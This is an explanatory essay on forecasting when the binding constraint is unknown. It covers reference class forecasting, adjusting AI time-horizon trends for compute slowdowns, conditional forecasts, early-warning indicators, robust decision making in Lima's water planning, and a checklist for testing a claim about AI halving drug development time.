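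The 30% is invented. To estimate it, a forecaster could collect similar old forecasts and count how often they omitted the constraint that eventually bound. CSIS's test of the chip supply, for example, left out high-bandwidth memory. If three of ten forecasts had such a gap, her estimate would be 30%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. She would also have to decide which old forecasts are similar enough and whether "chips" on a list already covers memory, then guess how tight the missing limit might be. The allowance therefore remains a judgement, though a better one than the zero that most lists imply.

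People tend to overlook what a list leaves out. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied diagrams that sort the causes of a failure into branches, such as the reasons a car won't start. People were "quite insensitive" to what the diagrams omitted. They also judged a branch more important when it was split in two. A forecaster who lists transformers, turbines and grid connections separately may therefore give power more weight than one who lists power as a single item.

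Forecasters can also use the size of past errors to set a range around a new forecast. Kaack et al. (2017) tested this on the US government's yearly energy projections, some of which had missed by several hundred per cent. A bell curve fitted to past errors gave good ranges for later errors, and did better than the government's own scenarios. Past errors already include the effects of obstacles that nobody foresaw, so a forecaster who uses them shouldn't add a separate allowance for such obstacles. The method needs a long series of forecasts made in much the same way, which few new technologies have.

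### Reference classes

Builders of large projects have had more practice than most forecasters at making predictions without knowing the binding constraint. In reference class forecasting, a planner picks a group of similar finished projects, works out how far each one ended up from its original estimate, and places her own project within that spread. She doesn't need to know what will go wrong, because the old projects' results already reflect problems that nobody had listed in advance.

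The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea behind reference class forecasting, and Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, brought it into public planning. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg blames bad estimates on honest optimism and on planners who understate costs to win approval. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) lists average cost overruns from work by Flyvbjerg and his co-authors: 40% for rail, 73% for information technology, 96% for dams and 157% for the Olympic Games. Dams also took 45% longer than planned, so a planner who expects to finish one in eight years should allow nearly twelve.

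Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared 39 British transport projects approved after that date with 68 American ones, whose planners had used computer simulations of the risks instead.

| | Share meant to finish within budget | Share that did |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, with reference classes | 50% | 62% |
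| United States, without | 70% | 53% |

Britain's 62% comes from only 39 projects, so it could be a 50% chance plus some luck, but the American shortfall is too large for luck to explain. The average British overrun was 5%, compared with 38% in a review of 50 public projects from before the change. That comparison is weaker because the earlier projects were not all in transport. Park also left out cancelled projects and counted only cost increases after the design was complete.

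A smaller overrun doesn't mean a cheaper project. If a road costs £130 million, raising its budget from £100 million to £130 million removes the overrun without saving any money. That is still a success for a forecaster, but it may not be for a government, because managers with a generous budget may spend all of it.

The method corrected the average much better than it predicted individual projects. The British results ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. The median project came in about 5% under, so a few large overruns pulled the average up. Someone forecasting a single project should use the whole spread, not just the average.

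Choosing the reference class is the hardest part. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects in which narrower classes gave more accurate but less reliable forecasts, because they contained fewer projects. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) found that the method beat simulation and another standard technique, but according to the review, only when the old projects closely resembled the new one. A 5-gigawatt AI campus could belong with data centres or with large power projects, and the two classes may give very different dates.

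In other cases, the method added little. Iceland's road planners already made accurate estimates. Among 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank financed, the method would have stopped some bad dams but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain.

A planner can combine a reference class with a detailed model of her own project. Suppose similar test benches took 24 months to install, with a typical error of 8 months, and the supplier's plan for the pump factory says 16 months, with a typical error of 4 months. The usual rule weights each estimate by one divided by its squared error, which gives about 17.6 months. If the supplier's past plans missed by 8 months, the two estimates get equal weight and the combined forecast is 20 months. In simulated decisions that the review describes, such a combination had smaller errors than either forecast alone. The method works badly if the planner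 accepts a supplier's claimed accuracy without checking it.

### Adjusting a trend for a new constraint

A trend already reflects the shortages that occurred while it was measured. By adjusting it only for a change in the constraint, a forecaster can allow for a new shortage without counting past ones twice.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, do this for METR's time horizon. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, while the computing power that developers used also grew at a steady rate. Their forecast is

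future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth),

with growth measured in doublings per year. If computing power used to quadruple every year and now only doubles, its growth has halved, and the horizon takes 14 months to double instead of seven. Chip shortages before 2025 don't enter the adjustment, because they affected both past rates.

They estimated future computing power from OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Systems that complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer for the harder target because more of the wait comes after growth slows.

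Nobody can yet compare these dates with the outcome, but Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of the model. They found that in two families of language models, each trained the same way at several sizes, time horizon rose with computing power along roughly parallel lines. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within families and tests. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and they don't consider the check decisive.

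A blended forecast can still go wrong if the trend changes for another reason, as happened here. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at at least 16 hours, about the limit of what METR's tests can measure. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take a little over three more doublings. Even at four months per doubling, AI would get there in 2027, before the slowdown in computing begins. The forecast delay for that milestone would disappear, although the reasoning about computing power could still be right for harder milestones.

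### Conditional forecasts

Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 covers what is technically feasible, not whether any company will spend the hundreds of billions of dollars that such a run would require. To forecast whether the run will happen, a forecaster has to include both. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody would pay for a feasible run, her 28% chance that the run is feasible becomes about a 17% chance that it happens. The 60% should be the chance of funding if the run is feasible, not the chance of funding in general, because investors are more willing to pay when power and chips are easy to get.

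A forecast would need a separate condition for a new rule on training runs. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* names investor sentiment, tight regulation, supply bottlenecks and the automation of research as the most credible reasons for current trends to change. Each could be forecast separately. Two people who disagree about a date may then find that they agree about chip supply and disagree only about investor sentiment.

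Conditional forecasts are easy to make but often hard to score. Whitfill and colleagues assume that there will be no software intelligence explosion. If one happens, their dates will be wrong, but their model will not have failed. A vague condition gives a forecaster an excuse for a wrong forecast, so a condition like "if investment continues" should specify an amount and a year. The forecaster should also publish the probability that the condition will hold, since anyone can check that forecast whether or not it does.

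### Testing a forecast against σ

When a forecast depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), it is often more useful to work backwards from the conclusion to the value of σ it requires. Suppose somebody claims that free cognitive work would double GDP with everything else fixed, and that such work accounts for a third of all costs. Under Jones and Tonetti's formula for an input that becomes unlimited, σ would have to be at least 0.63, and a tenfold gain would require 0.85. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, so anyone who predicts a doubling must either defend a much higher σ or name something the formula leaves out, such as displaced workers taking other jobs.

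The same test changes the forecast of time horizons. The forecast's main version assumes that only computing power produces better algorithms, so extra researchers add nothing. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues let labour replace some of the computing power, with σ equal to 1. Suppose that better algorithms and larger training runs each supplied half of past progress, that labour and computing power count equally in research, and that both grew equally fast. If growth in computing power then halved, growth in the time horizon would fall by 37.5% instead of 50%. If AI agents also made research labour grow two and a half times as fast as before, the time horizon's growth wouldn't fall at all.

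If σ is below 1, the extra labour would help less and less as computing power became relatively scarcer. The test can't show which value of σ is right. It is also misleading if σ changes as firms reorganise, because no single value would then be right for the whole period.

### What to watch

A forecaster can revise a forecast by following a few indicators, some of which change earlier in a shortage than others.

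| Indicator | When it usually moves | Common false signal |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | before the shortage | owners overstate or hide it |
| Share of world supply that one industry uses | before | other buyers leave the market |
| Lead times | as the shortage begins | the slowest orders get the attention |
| Order backlogs | as it begins | customers order twice |
| Spot prices | once buyers are competing | hoarding |

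A forecaster gets the earliest warning by comparing spare capacity with the lead time for adding more. If the AI chip designers' 11% share of leading-edge logic doubled every year from 2025, it would reach 100% in a little over three years, less time than it takes to build a new factory. So there was reason to worry well before TSMC reported that it couldn't keep up. But upgrading an existing factory takes only about two years, so the warning didn't prove that a shortage was coming.

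Rising prices mostly confirm shortages that buyers already know about. When the price of silicon soared in 2005, solar companies had already been short of it for about a year. Buyers with long-term contracts may notice even later. A rising price is stronger evidence of a shortage if lead times are also getting longer and customers are paying non-refundable deposits.

None of these shows by itself that an input limits the whole system. For electricity, a count of processors sitting idle for lack of power would be more direct evidence, but it would be available only after the bottleneck had begun.

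Two growth rates that can't both continue can also warn of a bottleneck years ahead. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. If both rates continued, the largest run's share of the world's new computing power would rise 1.6-fold a year. A run that needed 5% of the new computing power in 2026 would need about a third by 2030, and several companies want to train models at once. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that growth in training compute will become three or four times slower after some point in 2027–2029. If that is right, the share should stop rising around then, which anyone with figures for chip sales and the largest runs could check.

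### Plans that work in many futures

Sometimes forecasters can't agree on the possible outcomes or on how likely each one is. This is called deep uncertainty, and it makes multiplying probabilities of little use. Robust decision making starts from a plan instead. Analysts and decision makers agree on a goal, run the plan through a model of many different futures, and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then change the plan so that it fails less often, or so that they will notice those conditions in time to do something else.

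Lima's water utility, SEDAPAL, used this method between 2013 and 2015. Lima gets about 6 millimetres of rain a year, so its nearly ten million people depend on rivers from the mountains. SEDAPAL was considering 14 projects, including reservoirs, tunnels and treatment plants, at a total cost of $2.7 billion. Some climate models projected more rain in the mountains and others projected less.

In *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector*, Kalra, Groves and colleagues (2015) describe how they and the utility built 300 scenarios for 2040. River flows ranged from 60% below past levels to 90% above, and demand ranged from slightly below today's level to about double. They ran each scenario twice, once with three projects that might prove impossible to build and once without them. The goal was to meet at least 90% of demand 90% of the time.

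Ten of the projects met that goal in as many futures as all 14 did, and cost about 25% less. One reservoir reduced the supply in dry futures because it took water from the same river as a more effective treatment plant. Three projects were worth building whatever happened, and together they cost $794 million.

SEDAPAL could decide on the rest later, using signposts, which are conditions planners watch for to know when to take the next step. It would first find out whether it could build two projects that needed the cooperation of other authorities. Without them, it could meet its goal only if demand stayed below its own projection or the rivers carried far more water than before. Later it would watch demand and river flow and add up to four more projects if necessary. In the worst futures, no combination of the 14 projects was enough, so the utility would also need to reduce waste and demand.

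This use of the method is well documented, but it does not yet show whether the method works. The people who did the analysis wrote the report, the savings come from their model, and 2040 is still far off. The utility's later work suggests the approach was at least useful to planners, since PreventionWeb's *Preparing for future droughts in Lima, Peru* describes a second study that applied the approach to the city's drought plan.

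Robust decision making can still miss a constraint that nobody put in the model. The 300 futures varied river flow and demand, but not, for example, the price of building a tunnel. The futures are also not equally likely, so a plan that fails in 60 of the 300 doesn't have a 20% chance of failing, though readers may easily assume it does.

Staged investment applies the same thinking to one purchase. Suppose the pump factory may need a second test bench, which would cost $1 million and take 18 months to build. The manager thinks there is a 50% chance that orders will grow enough to fill the old bench, and she will know in a year. If they do, each month without the new bench will cost her $100,000. She could spend $200,000 of the total now to get the permit and lay the foundations, which would leave six months of work.

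| Decision today | Cost if orders grow | Cost if they don't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order the whole bench | $1.6 million | $1.0 million | $1.3 million |
| Wait a year | $2.8 million | nothing | $1.4 million |
| Permit and foundations only | $1.6 million | $0.2 million | $0.9 million |

The staged plan is better because the slow part of the job is also cheap. AI companies are in a similar position when they pay a deposit to hold a place in a queue for power equipment. If the slow part were expensive, as with a chip factory, she would have to commit most of the money before knowing whether she needed it.

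### A checklist for one claim

The claim that AI will halve drug development time by 2035 is too vague for anyone to say in 2036 whether it came true. These questions make it specific enough to check.

1. What does the clock measure? If it runs from the start of phase 1 trials to approval, BIO's average was 10.5 years, so half is about 5.25 years. Neither faster design of compounds nor a higher success rate would then count.
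2. Which drugs count? If the claim covers every drug approved in 2035, it includes many that are already in trials. Suppose half of them take nine years. The other half would then have to take a year and a half for the average to reach 5.25. A claim about drugs that enter trials in 2030 would be easier to meet, but nobody could settle it until well after 2035, because the slow ones would still be unfinished.
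3. How much faster would each step have to be? If the regulator's review still takes 1.3 years, the three trial phases have to shrink from 9.2 years to just under four, a cut of 57%.
4. What could stop that? Candidates include recruiting patients, waiting for slow diseases to respond, and building factories. The forecaster should also leave room for something that isn't on her list.
5. Which past cases are similar? Covid-19 vaccines are a poor reference class for most drugs, because infections were unusually common during their trials. Earlier tools that were supposed to speed up drug development would be a better one.
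6. What has to be true first? Regulators might have to accept early measurements in place of long follow-up, and companies might have to pay for the next phase before the last one ends.

An average drug that takes 5.25 years from the start of trials to approval would have to enter trials in early 2030 to be approved in mid-2035. If all three phases shrank by the same proportion, the claim would imply these forecasts.

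| Forecast | Average in 2011–2020 | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators accept an early measurement for at least one common, slow disease where they used to require years of follow-up | not applicable | end of 2029 |
| Phase 1 takes about 1.0 year | 2.3 years | 2031 |
| Phase 2 takes about 1.5 years | 3.6 years | late 2032 |
| Phase 3 takes about 1.4 years | 3.3 years | early 2034 |
| The whole process takes at most 5.25 years | 10.5 years | early 2036 |

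A missed date in the middle rows wouldn't prove the forecast wrong, because a shorter phase 3 could make up for a slow phase 2. But if phase 1 trials still took two years in 2031, the later phases would have less than two years in total.

The forecaster can then assign a probability to each condition. Suppose she gives a 25% chance that AI makes such short trials scientifically possible for typical drugs by 2030, a 60% chance that regulators accept them if they are possible, and a 50% chance that companies change their methods quickly enough if regulators accept them. The combined probability is 7.5%, and a 20% chance that some unlisted obstacle blocks the change lowers it to 6%. These numbers are only an illustration, but somebody who believes the claim would have to say which of them is too low.

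The claim also says that AI will be the cause. To check that, she could compare drugs that companies developed with a lot of help from AI to other drugs for similar diseases that entered trials in the same year. If both groups took half as long as before, the reason might be a change in the rules rather than AI.
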